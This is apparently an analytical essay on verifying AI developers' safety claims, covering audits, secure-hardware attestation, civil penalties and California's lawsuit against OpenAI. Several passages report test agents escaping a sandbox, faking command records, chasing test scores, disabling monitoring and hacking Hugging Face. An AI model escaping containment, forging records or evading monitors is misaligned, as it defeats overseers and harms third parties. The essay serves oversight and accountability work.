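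In one game, teams of researchers searched for a hidden objective that Anthropic had deliberately trained into a model. Three teams with deeper access found the objective, and one team without that access did not. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the game is better evidence that deeper access helps than that any particular method of reading a model's internals works.

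The proposed pilot would combine a probe with two other kinds of internal evidence. One comes from switching off or replacing parts of the model to see which ones are responsible for a refusal, and the other from comparing the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum scores in advance, and the verifier would have to publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the developer's results. The most serious objection, according to the proposal, is that these methods might only replace one kind of unjustified confidence with another. A company could also train its model to produce reassuring internal signals, which requiring three kinds of evidence makes harder but not impossible. Parts of the method are also not yet practical in secure hardware for the largest models.

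It is better to ask the developer for claims that somebody can check. A verifier can establish whether the company ran a model in a closed environment, read its logs, and reported its escapes, even if nobody can tell whether the model has a hidden objective. In the July incident, OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but they installed software from a shared package repository that, as far as Wijk and colleagues understood, was not designed to keep users' activity separate. An engineer who reviewed that arrangement could have disproved a claim of isolation without assessing the agents' objectives. The problem is easier to see in hindsight, but security reviewers routinely ask what two supposedly separate machines have in common.

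Incident records help for the same reason. If a developer claims that attempts to get around restrictions are rare, the verifier can check how many attempts the developer's logs record and how that number changes from one model to the next. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if oversight bodies accepted evidence about processes as sufficient for catastrophic-risk claims.

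Process evidence shows that a barrier was in place, but not that the barrier would stop a more capable model. It is also of little help once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer no longer controls where the model runs.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

The investigation of the July attack is an unusually well-documented case of outsiders examining an incident using a company's own records. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models worth about $400,000.

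Wijk and colleagues received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

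They had some of the access that belongs to AAL-2, but less time than even AAL-1 normally allows.

Their check for missing transcripts is worth copying. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. A company that wanted to hide a troublesome group of agents would have had to remove those agents' messages from the board too. Even if all 100 messages had been found in the transcripts, up to about 3% of the board's messages could still have been missing from them, by the same calculation as before.

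A report written after the planned two days would probably have contained a mistake that the extra visits corrected. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, it added a much broader set covering the agents that had used the board. Wijk and colleagues had believed that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, and learned only then that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

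They established how the agents communicated, that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test would score them. They were less certain whether the records were genuine. Agents had found a way to fake the record of what they ran, so at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, showed output from a different command than the one the agent appeared to have run. All the examples they found were small and obvious experiments. They could have missed a more skilful fake, so an auditor should insist on records that the model cannot alter.

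The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets, and described a plainly deceptive act too leniently. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. It would have been sensible to repeat some of the analysis with another company's model.

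OpenAI also limited the questions. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as July 7 to 13, and nearly all the data came from those days. The scope excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had gone on since May, and their compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. It also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's plans to prevent it from happening again.

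The investigation did not check OpenAI's own account of the incident either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* appeared on the same day, but Wijk and colleagues had not seen it before publication, and their agreement did not cover confirming its claims. OpenAI writes in the report that the outside assessment informed its analysis, which a reader could easily mistake for confirmation by METR. OpenAI did engage the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's adviser.

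OpenAI could redact non-public information from *Brief independent investigation*, and one reader in the LessWrong discussion objected that nobody should therefore call the work independent. This is too harsh on the findings, because the investigators were allowed to describe their terms, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. The objection is fairer as a criticism of the terms, because Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. Investigators with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about this.

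### Proving which test ran on which model

Secure hardware can settle a narrower kind of dispute, such as whether a company's good test result came from the version of the model it claims to have tested. An auditor may doubt this, but the company does not want to hand over its weights, and the auditor does not want to hand over her questions because the company could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for them to run the test without trusting each other.

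The test runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed section of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. The hardware calculates a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It can then sign a statement about those hashes with a secret key that nobody can extract.

1. If the model is too large, the sealed environment makes a compressed copy and signs a record linking the copy to the original.
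2. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. The environment runs the test and publishes the score, with a signed record of which model and which test produced it.
3. When a customer later uses the model in such an environment, the hardware checks that it is the audited one and refuses to run any other. It signs each answer, so that the customer can prove where it came from.

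The team built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It worked, but the sealed version produced fewer than two tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. The team reports an extra cost of 21.7 times, but according to the paper's price table, that is the cost of using a general-purpose processor without the sealed environment. With the sealed environment, the cost was about 48 times as high. Schnabl and colleagues expect that suitable graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times. However, the secure processors they considered could not yet work together on one model, and frontier models are much too large for a single processor.

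The hardware can prove that a compressed model came from the original but not that the two behave alike. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly, and the original answered 58.9%. An auditor who tests only the compressed copy might therefore miss a dangerous ability in the original.

Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware. Running the same test on several manufacturers' machines would make a false result less likely, but it would give thieves more places to attack, since a flaw in any one machine could expose the model's weights.

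In a civil case, a signed record would be excellent evidence of which version a company had tested and what score it got. It would not show whether the test was any good, whether the model had recognised it as a test, or what the company did with models it never submitted. It also couldn't establish that "all agentic tests run in an isolated network", because those tests may have run on other machines.

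### When a passed check misleads

A narrow check can do harm if people think it proves more than it does. An AAL-1 auditor might report that in three weeks of testing through an API, she found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The company's press release might then say that independent experts had found the model safe. A hospital or government department might rely on that claim and do fewer checks of its own.

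A company could also use a passed check in court as evidence that a false statement fell within SB 53's good-faith exception. That is fair if the auditor examined what the statement described. If the company let the auditor see only its best-run laboratory, the audit shows very little about whether the statement was reasonable, and the state would need to know what the auditor was not allowed to see.

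Every published audit should identify the exact version of the model, list the access that the auditor requested but did not get, and state the conditions under which its findings expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true, for example because the company has changed the model or its filters.

Verifiers should also publish how often they catch planted problems. Researchers already train models with hidden objectives for this purpose, and a regulator could slip such a model, or a set of doctored logs, into a verifier's work to estimate the missing detection rate. If a verifier caught nine out of ten planted objectives, and real ones were equally easy to find, a clean result would reduce the 10% chance in the earlier example to about 1%. Real objectives may well be harder to find, so this estimate would probably be too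 optimistic, but a verifier that missed half of the planted ones should not call a model safe.

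## Civil penalties and whether they deter

A civil penalty does little to deter a false safety claim if a company earns more from the claim than it pays in penalties, even when a verifier can prove the claim false. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every 13 minutes.

### What each regime charges

The California Legislature lets the court set the exact amount according to how severe the violation is. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) penalises the same failures as SB 53 but allows up to $3 million for each violation after the first. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the version that went to the governor, uses New York's amounts and also allows them when a developer skips its annual audit.

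California and New York both started with much higher penalties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that legislators had reduced SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million. New York's 2026 amendment cut the penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A column in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the new stakes "modest" and reported that Governor Hochul had pressed for the reduction.

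The FRONTIER Act entry follows the July 2026 text.

| Regime | Penalty | Who may seek or impose it | Right to cure | Whether intent matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | State Attorney General | None | No, but a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation | State Attorney General | None | Same as California |
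| Illinois SB 315 | Same as New York | State Attorney General | None | Same as California |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million per day for breaching an emergency order | US Attorney General; also state attorneys general who opt in, except for emergency orders | Only around provisional emergency orders | Knowledge required for false statements in transparency reports |
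| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | At least $1 million per day | Federal government | None | No |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | None, though the Commission can accept binding commitments | Intent or negligence required |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | No figure; rises with repetition and global revenue | Government agency | None proposed | Required for false statements, but not for misleading ones |

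Developers can also owe much smaller sums for failing to register. After a hearing, Illinois's emergency management agency can fine them $1,000 a day, although this raises the constitutional question of whether an agency can impose fines without a jury. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) gives the same daily amount for New York, and the FRONTIER Act would charge $10,000.

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes civil penalties for failing to run required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report an incident. It does not propose a penalty for a company that breaks its own safety framework. Instead, the company would have to certify each year that it had complied, and could owe a penalty if the certificate was materially false. A regulator could therefore have trouble penalising a company that broke its safety framework during the year but admitted it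 when the certificate was due.

The proposal also drops the 30-day cure period in Anthropic's 2025 plan. A cure period makes sense when a company has forgotten to publish a form, but it removes most of the deterrent against false statements, because the company can wait until someone notices the falsehood and then correct it without a penalty.

The rules on who may sue affect the total penalty as well as the likelihood of a lawsuit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonized, so from 2027 one false statement on a website could violate all three and cost $3 million. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a federal lawsuit would pause any state lawsuit over the same violations. Allowing state attorneys general to sue would make a lawsuit more likely, but they could not each collect a separate penalty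 for the same violation.

### Comparing the penalty with the gain

Gary Becker set out the usual economic account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that someone catches the company and a court holds it liable, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue has promised to finish a set of biological tests before releasing a model. The tests would delay the release by a month, so the company skips them and claims to have done them. If the month is worth a twelfth of its yearly revenue, the company gains about $3.3 billion. With a 30% chance of liability, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by 0.3, or about $11.1 billion, to deter the company.

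| Regime | Most that one 30-day breach could cost | What it would take to reach $11.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | About 11,100 violations |
| New York RAISE Act or Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat offender | About 3,700 violations |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary breach | $30 million | About 30 years of daily penalties |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $300 million | About 3 years of daily penalties |
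| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | At least $30 million, with no maximum | About 30 years at the minimum rate |
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | More than a single fine allows |
| Anthropic's proposal | No figure | A rate of about 28% of yearly revenue |

The EU's penalty of 3% of annual revenue is the strongest of these for a very large company, but it equals only 11 days' revenue. If the chance of being held liable is 30%, it would deter breaches worth up to about three days' revenue to the company.

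The example probably overstates the gain. A company that delays a new model still sells its old ones, some customers will buy a month later, and only part of the lost revenue would have been profit. If the new model would raise revenue by 10%, a month's delay costs about $333 million, and the penalty needs to exceed only $1.1 billion. The EU's maximum would then be just high enough to deter, while the American maximums for a single breach would still be much too low. But a month's lead may be worth more than a month's revenue if large customers are about to sign multi-year contracts.

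The chance of liability also varies widely by violation. Anyone can notice that a transparency report is missing, so a company that skips one should expect to be held liable. An annual audit in Illinois would probably be nearly as hard to skip unnoticed. A basic audit would probably cost less than $1 million, so even a $1 million penalty should persuade a company to buy one. A false claim about an internal test is much harder to discover, so the chance of liability could easily be 5% instead of 30%. The penalty needed in the first example would then be about $67 billion.

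Regulators may not collect the fines they impose, because courts can overturn them. A list of penalties compiled by the software company Surfshark (2026) cites a Reuters report that an Italian court scrapped a €15 million privacy fine on OpenAI.

Since no legislature is likely to approve a $67 billion fine, it may be easier to reduce what a company gains by skipping tests. A court order that keeps a model off the market until the company finishes the tests takes away the month it tried to save. The superseded text in the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026) let the Attorney General seek an injunction, but the amended penalty section mentions only money, so the Attorney General would now have to rely on other state law. The FRONTIER Act does provide for injunctions to enforce its reporting and verification duties.

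### What counts as one violation

The total also depends on how a court counts. In the lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint names two defendants and refers to more than 80 incidents. If each incident is one violation, the state could collect about

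80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

This penalty would be negligible for OpenAI. But if a court instead counted each person a company had misled about safety as a separate violation, and there were 5 million of them in California, the company would owe up to $12.5 billion under the Unfair Competition Law, at $2,500 per violation. SB 53's maximum per violation is 400 times higher, but the older law could still produce a larger total, even exceeding the $11.1 billion in the example.

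California courts have had to decide how to count violations. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person to whom the sellers had made false statements, no matter how many false statements that person was told.

Penalties charged per violation can add up to large sums against a big company. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, a case about misleading information on pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted about 275,000 violations, largely from materials the company had circulated. He imposed $1,250 for each, half the maximum, totaling $344 million. In 2022 the Court of Appeal reduced this to $302 million because the state had not proved what the company's sales staff said in conversations with doctors. In a case against the online retailer Overstock over misleading price comparisons,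 the trial court instead counted violations by the day, and the penalty came to about $6.8 million.

Judges have other ways to limit the total. Under the Unfair Competition Law, they must consider the defendant's wealth and how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was. They can set the amount per violation far below $2,500. The state and federal constitutions also forbid excessive fines. In a 2005 tobacco case, the California Supreme Court told judges to consider the defendant's culpability and ability to pay, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, and the penalties in similar laws.

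A judge is therefore unlikely to treat every chatbot user as the victim of a sentence deep in a system card. If the state could show that 50,000 Californians had read the sentence, penalties at the pelvic mesh rate would come to $62.5 million. That is far below $12.5 billion but more than 60 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. A safety claim in an advertisement would have many more readers, and the state could more easily prove that they saw it.

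SB 53 does not define a violation, so it is unclear how courts will count them. The penalty applies to a developer that "makes a statement", so a company could argue that it owes one penalty however many people read the statement. The count is less certain when a company breaches its framework. A company that ran 80 tests outside the isolated network it had promised to use might owe $1 million for breaking the promise or $80 million for breaking it 80 times. Because SB 53 does not limit remedies under other laws, the Attorney General could probably also argue that a false statement was an unfair business practice, with a separate violation for each person it misled.

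The FRONTIER Act treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. This works well for a missing report but less well for a false one, because it is unclear when that violation ends. If the violation consists of making the statement, it may end the same day, and the penalty would be $1 million. If it continues for as long as the statement stays online, the penalty for a year would be $365 million. A sentence in the bill could specify which reading applies.

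Legislators sometimes specify the unit for counting violations. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly (2025) on children's data would set penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Frontier AI laws would need several units, because a stolen model may have no identifiable victims on the day of the theft. Counting by the day would suit missing documents and unreported incidents. For false statements, a reasonable unit would be each person who saw the claim, with a minimum penalty based on revenue for claims that only officials read.

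### Fines as a cost of business

Critics of fines argue that a rich company will treat them as another expense. They can point to Facebook, which agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had broken a 2012 privacy order. The fine was about 9% of its revenue in the previous year, three times the EU's maximum rate for AI developers. The share price rose when newspapers reported the amount, presumably because investors had feared something worse. In 2023 the commission accused the company of also breaking the new order that came with the settlement, which the company disputed.

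Evidence from American paper mills suggests that fines can deter much more effectively than this. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that in the year after an additional fine for water pollution, the statewide violation rate among large pulp and paper mills fell by about two-thirds. Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the one that had, which suggests that managers were reacting to the regulator's proven willingness to punish. Non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect.

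Those fines were usually small compared with what a mill earns, so small fines may deter more than a simple comparison of penalty and gain suggests. But the mills had to report their discharges regularly, often monthly, and state inspectors visited them, so a manager who heard about a neighbour's fine could easily imagine being next. AI companies have less reason to expect a fine until states check their claims regularly. The mills also measured their own discharges, and some may have reported less pollution without producing less, though lying in those reports was a crime.

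A company that has already decided to skip a $300 million test will not change its mind over a $1 million fine. But much carelessness costs far less to avoid. An engineer might need two days to check whether a test network is really closed, and even a modest penalty could be reason enough for her manager to give her the time. SB 53's penalties are therefore probably large enough to improve record-keeping but too small to affect the timing of an important release.

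A penalty is harder to treat as an expense when the people who made the decision are personally liable. In a separate lawsuit over harm to ChatGPT users, the Florida Attorney General is trying to hold Sam Altman personally liable. That suit also seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's amount, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Personal liability could make executives ask better questions before they approve a system card, but it could also make them avoid getting the answers in writing. None of the three state frontier laws penalizes executives. Anthropic's proposal would at least require each company to name the officer primarily accountable for its framework.

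### Whether large fines make companies less candid

A company that records its failures carefully also creates evidence against itself. OpenAI itself told the Attorney General's office about the more than 80 incidents counted in California's complaint. A lawyer at another company might conclude that it should record fewer incidents.

Aviation provides evidence that fear of punishment can suppress reports. Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment if they reported their own mistakes, and they filed about 15 reports a year. Denmark then introduced confidential reporting without punishment for most honest errors, and controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year. The increase probably reflects more reporting rather than more mistakes. The example is stronger evidence for protecting engineers who report than for protecting their employers, because the controllers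 worried about their own careers, while an AI company has lawyers and can weigh a fine against the benefits of cooperation.

The size of the fine also matters less than what it is for. None of the frontier laws makes it an offence merely to have an incident, but all of them penalise a failure to report one. Suppose a developer had 80 incidents that met the FRONTIER Act's definition and hid them for 30 days after the deadline. It could owe

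80 × 30 × $1 million = $2.4 billion.

A company would avoid the whole penalty by reporting on time. A high penalty of this kind encourages candour, as long as the company thinks there is a fair chance of being found out.

A company may stay silent when a report would reveal another violation, such as a broken promise to isolate tests. Suppose the penalty for that violation is $100 million, and the company has a 30% chance of paying it if it stays silent. Silence then costs $30 million on average, while confessing costs $100 million. The company will confess only if the law reduces its penalty by more than 70%, or if hiding the violation carries an extra penalty of more than about $233 million. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that such a discount need not weaken deterrence, because the average cost of breaking the rule stays about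 the same, at $30 million in this example.

The US Environmental Protection Agency already offers discounts of about this size. It forgives 75% of the punitive part of a penalty if a company reports a violation within 21 days of discovering it, corrects it promptly and meets several other conditions. It forgives all of the punitive part if the company also found the violation through a systematic audit. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule, so reporting a violation doesn't make it profitable.

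The state AI laws have no equivalent of the environmental penalty discount for breaches that a company finds and reports itself. A judge assessing severity could be more lenient if a company confessed promptly, but a company deciding whether to report cannot rely on that. Legislators could add a similar discount. They should not extend it to safety claims that a company knew were false when it published them, because doing so would give other companies less reason to tell the truth in the first place.

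### Reputation, customers and insurers

Some opponents of higher fines argue that the market punishes dishonest companies more severely than courts do. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, found strong support for this among 585 companies that American authorities had pursued for financial misrepresentation. The average loss of market value from a damaged reputation was about 7.5 times all fines and legal settlements combined.

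But the result depends on who the victims are. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, covers 478 violations. The companies involved also lost market value, but only about as much as they had to pay in legal penalties and costs. Investors and lenders avoid a company that has lied to them, but customers seem to care less when a company pollutes a river used by somebody else.

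False safety claims can harm a developer's customers or outsiders. A bank that buys an AI system because the developer says it cannot leak customer data will be angry if the claim proves false, and other banks will hear about it. A claim about biological weapons mostly concerns people who never bought anything from the developer. The market will therefore probably punish ordinary security failures better than it punishes lies about catastrophic risk, which the frontier laws target.

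Reputational damage also depends on someone establishing the facts. In the accounting cases, much of the damage came after an investigation or a correction exposed the falsehood. A published finding by a regulator could therefore cost an AI company much more than a $1 million penalty. A settlement in which the company admits nothing and the evidence stays secret would remove much of that effect. An attorney general with a strong case might do better to accept a smaller payment in return for a detailed public statement of what the company did.

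Insurers could give developers some incentive to improve safety by charging more for weak safeguards or refusing cover. They examine a client before harm occurs, whereas most penalties come afterwards. But no private policy would cover a disaster with hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, so neither the insurer nor the company has to account for the full cost of the worst outcomes. Some insurers are also withdrawing from the field, and since January 2026 standard wording has been available for excluding generative AI from American business liability policies. California forbids insurers to pay civil penalties that the Attorney General wins under the Unfair Competition Law, so a company that loses such a case has to pay them itself.

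## Lawsuits under consumer-protection and nuisance law

An attorney general can sue over a false safety claim without an AI law, because every American state bans deceptive business practices. Officials can also ask a court to end a public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a whole community, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under both kinds of law on November 16, 2026, four months after the company's AI agents hacked another business.

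### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sandbox meant to keep them off the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

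The direct damage seems to have been small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data. Presumably it meant its own customers' data, but a hurried reader could easily think the statement also covered Hugging Face's customers.

Bonta's case is mostly about what happened before the attack. He alleges in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that for weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state also objects that OpenAI leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments on models.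 Capability tests often require this, which weakens the objection, but it makes containing the models within the test environment much more important.

The state describes other intrusions, including one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it reported to Bonta's office. International Business Times UK cautions against reading the larger number as 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

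### What California alleges and wants

The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, and that its sandboxes could contain the models. Bonta calls these assurances misleading and says OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The second claim is that the testing itself is a public nuisance.

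OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had found. He also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack, according to the Associated Press. The problem does extend beyond OpenAI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Pusateri's objection may be a fair complaint about Bonta's choice of defendant, but it is a weak answer to the deception claim, because a rival's security failure does not make OpenAI's statements true.

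The state is asking for civil penalties, the return of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations. The profits would be hard to calculate, because an internal test earns nothing. The court order the state seeks probably matters more than the money. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the order would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

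In mid-November 2026 no court had yet ruled on any of these allegations.

### Why SB 53 is not in the caption

The complaint's caption cites section 17200 and a Civil Code section on nuisance, but not SB 53. The International Business Times UK summary also lists no separate claim under SB 53, and the only civil penalty it mentions is the older law's $2,500. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because a breach of almost any other law counts as an "unlawful" practice under section 17200.

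It is a little surprising that the caption doesn't mention SB 53, since Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. But an internal policy is not necessarily part of the published framework that SB 53 enforces, and he may not yet have the records to tell whether these policies were. He could ask to amend the complaint once he has those records.

He would also have good reasons to lead with the older laws. OpenAI could argue that a break-in affecting five datasets is very far from a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. Section 17200 has no good-faith exception. It also lets a judge order a company to change how it tests its models, while SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a penalty. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier draft of SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" focused on transparency, and an unsafe experiment is not mainly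 a failure of transparency. If Congress displaced the state AI laws, a case based on general consumer law would also have a better chance of surviving.

Bonta may also be able to enforce an agreement with OpenAI, an option few attorneys general have. When he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an article in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks that relays a Politico report. If OpenAI broke that agreement, the state would not have to show that anyone was likely to be deceived.

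### Proving deception

Under the fraud branch of section 17200, the state has to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived. It does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on a statement and lost money. This is much easier than proving ordinary fraud, but OpenAI can contest every step.

The state needs a statement specific enough to be proved false, because courts ignore vague praise, which lawyers call puffery. *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), which the advocacy group EPIC submitted to federal regulators, quotes OpenAI's aim of "safe and beneficial" AI, a phrase nobody could test. "Constant oversight" is much better for the state, because an hour without oversight would disprove it. But that phrase comes from the state's summary, and a judge will look at what OpenAI actually wrote. If OpenAI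 wrote that it "invests heavily in monitoring", the state's claim is much weaker.

In 2014, a California appeals court let a restaurant owner sue the review site Yelp over its claims about how well its filter removed unreliable reviews. The court treated these as factual claims about a product rather than puffery. OpenAI's claims about its sandboxes seem at least as specific, if the state's summary of them is accurate.

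The statement must also have been false or misleading when OpenAI made it. The sandbox's failure in the July attack does not prove that a description published in March was wrong, because engineers change test networks all the time. The state therefore needs dated network settings and logs. Internal emails may also help. After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR. If those researchers had complained before the company published an assurance about robust monitoring, their messages would be excellent evidence. Any assurance that OpenAI repeated after the first signs of escape should be the easiest to challenge.

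The gap between 80 incidents and the 27 published is weaker evidence of deception than it looks, because a partial list misleads people only if they would reasonably think it complete. OpenAI might reply that it was still reviewing the others or that they were trivial. The state would want to see how the company introduced the list and what it knew at the time of publication.

The state would probably have the most trouble showing that OpenAI's assurances mattered to its customers. A reasonable person who pays for ChatGPT to help with emails may never have wondered how OpenAI tests unreleased models, and might buy it anyway after finding out. Hugging Face was the victim of the attack, but not because it had believed OpenAI's assurances. The state has a stronger argument about business customers. A bank that stores documents with OpenAI would care a great deal that rogue agents could obtain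 administrator access to OpenAI's systems. Customers may also care how a company behaves even when its product is unaffected. Here the state can cite the California Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *Kasky v. Nike*, which let a suit go ahead over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories.

The other two branches of section 17200, "unlawful" and "unfair," do not require a deceived audience. The break-in would be an unlawful practice if it violated California's computer-crime law, for example. But that law generally covers someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission, and OpenAI can say that no employee knew what the agents were doing. The state could answer that the company knew its agents tended to do such things and ran them anyway, but it is far from clear that a court would accept this as knowledge of a particular break-in. Under the "unfair"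 branch, judges often weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, and the same weighing is a large part of the nuisance claim.

### Proving a public nuisance

For the nuisance claim, the state must show that OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit this standard easily, because a break-in at a private company is normally a wrong against that company and its customers. Bonta responds that any service that relies on a computer or the internet could be attacked next, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The state lists power grids, hospitals and banks among possible targets.

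The claim could still succeed even though those attacks have not happened. A court can find that explosives stored in the middle of a town are a nuisance before they go off. But the judge would need evidence that serious harm to the public is likely, and the 80 incidents matter most as evidence of that. They would prove little if most involved an agent opening a web page it should not have opened, but ten cases of access to someone else's server would start to show a pattern. The intrusion into an Australian government health portal in June looks more like harm to a public institution than the Hugging Face attack does, but OpenAI would point out that the community affected was in Australia, not California.

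To decide whether the interference was unreasonable, the court would weigh the harm against the social value of OpenAI's conduct. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the value of unsafe testing. OpenAI can reply that tests of hacking ability protect the public and that governments want developers to run them. The state seems to have the better argument, because OpenAI could have run the same tests in a properly closed environment and kept nearly all of the benefit. Showing that other labs had similar trouble would not be a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast, and a federal appeals court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

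American courts disagree about how far nuisance law should extend to modern business. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 a California trial judge rejected nuisance claims against opioid makers because the local governments suing them had not shown that misleading marketing led to medically unjustified prescriptions. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment the same month, partly because the manufacturer did not control its pills after selling them. OpenAI cannot easily use that argument, since it was running the agents itself.

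OpenAI can argue that the problem is over. It says it has since built more isolated test environments and tightened internet access. According to the Associated Press, the state replies by citing an October report in which OpenAI said that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

### Florida's request for outside oversight

On June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Florida sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land. *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*, from the technology news site The Decoder, calls it unusual to treat a chatbot as a defective product and a public nuisance. By November, at least eight states had sued over similar harms.

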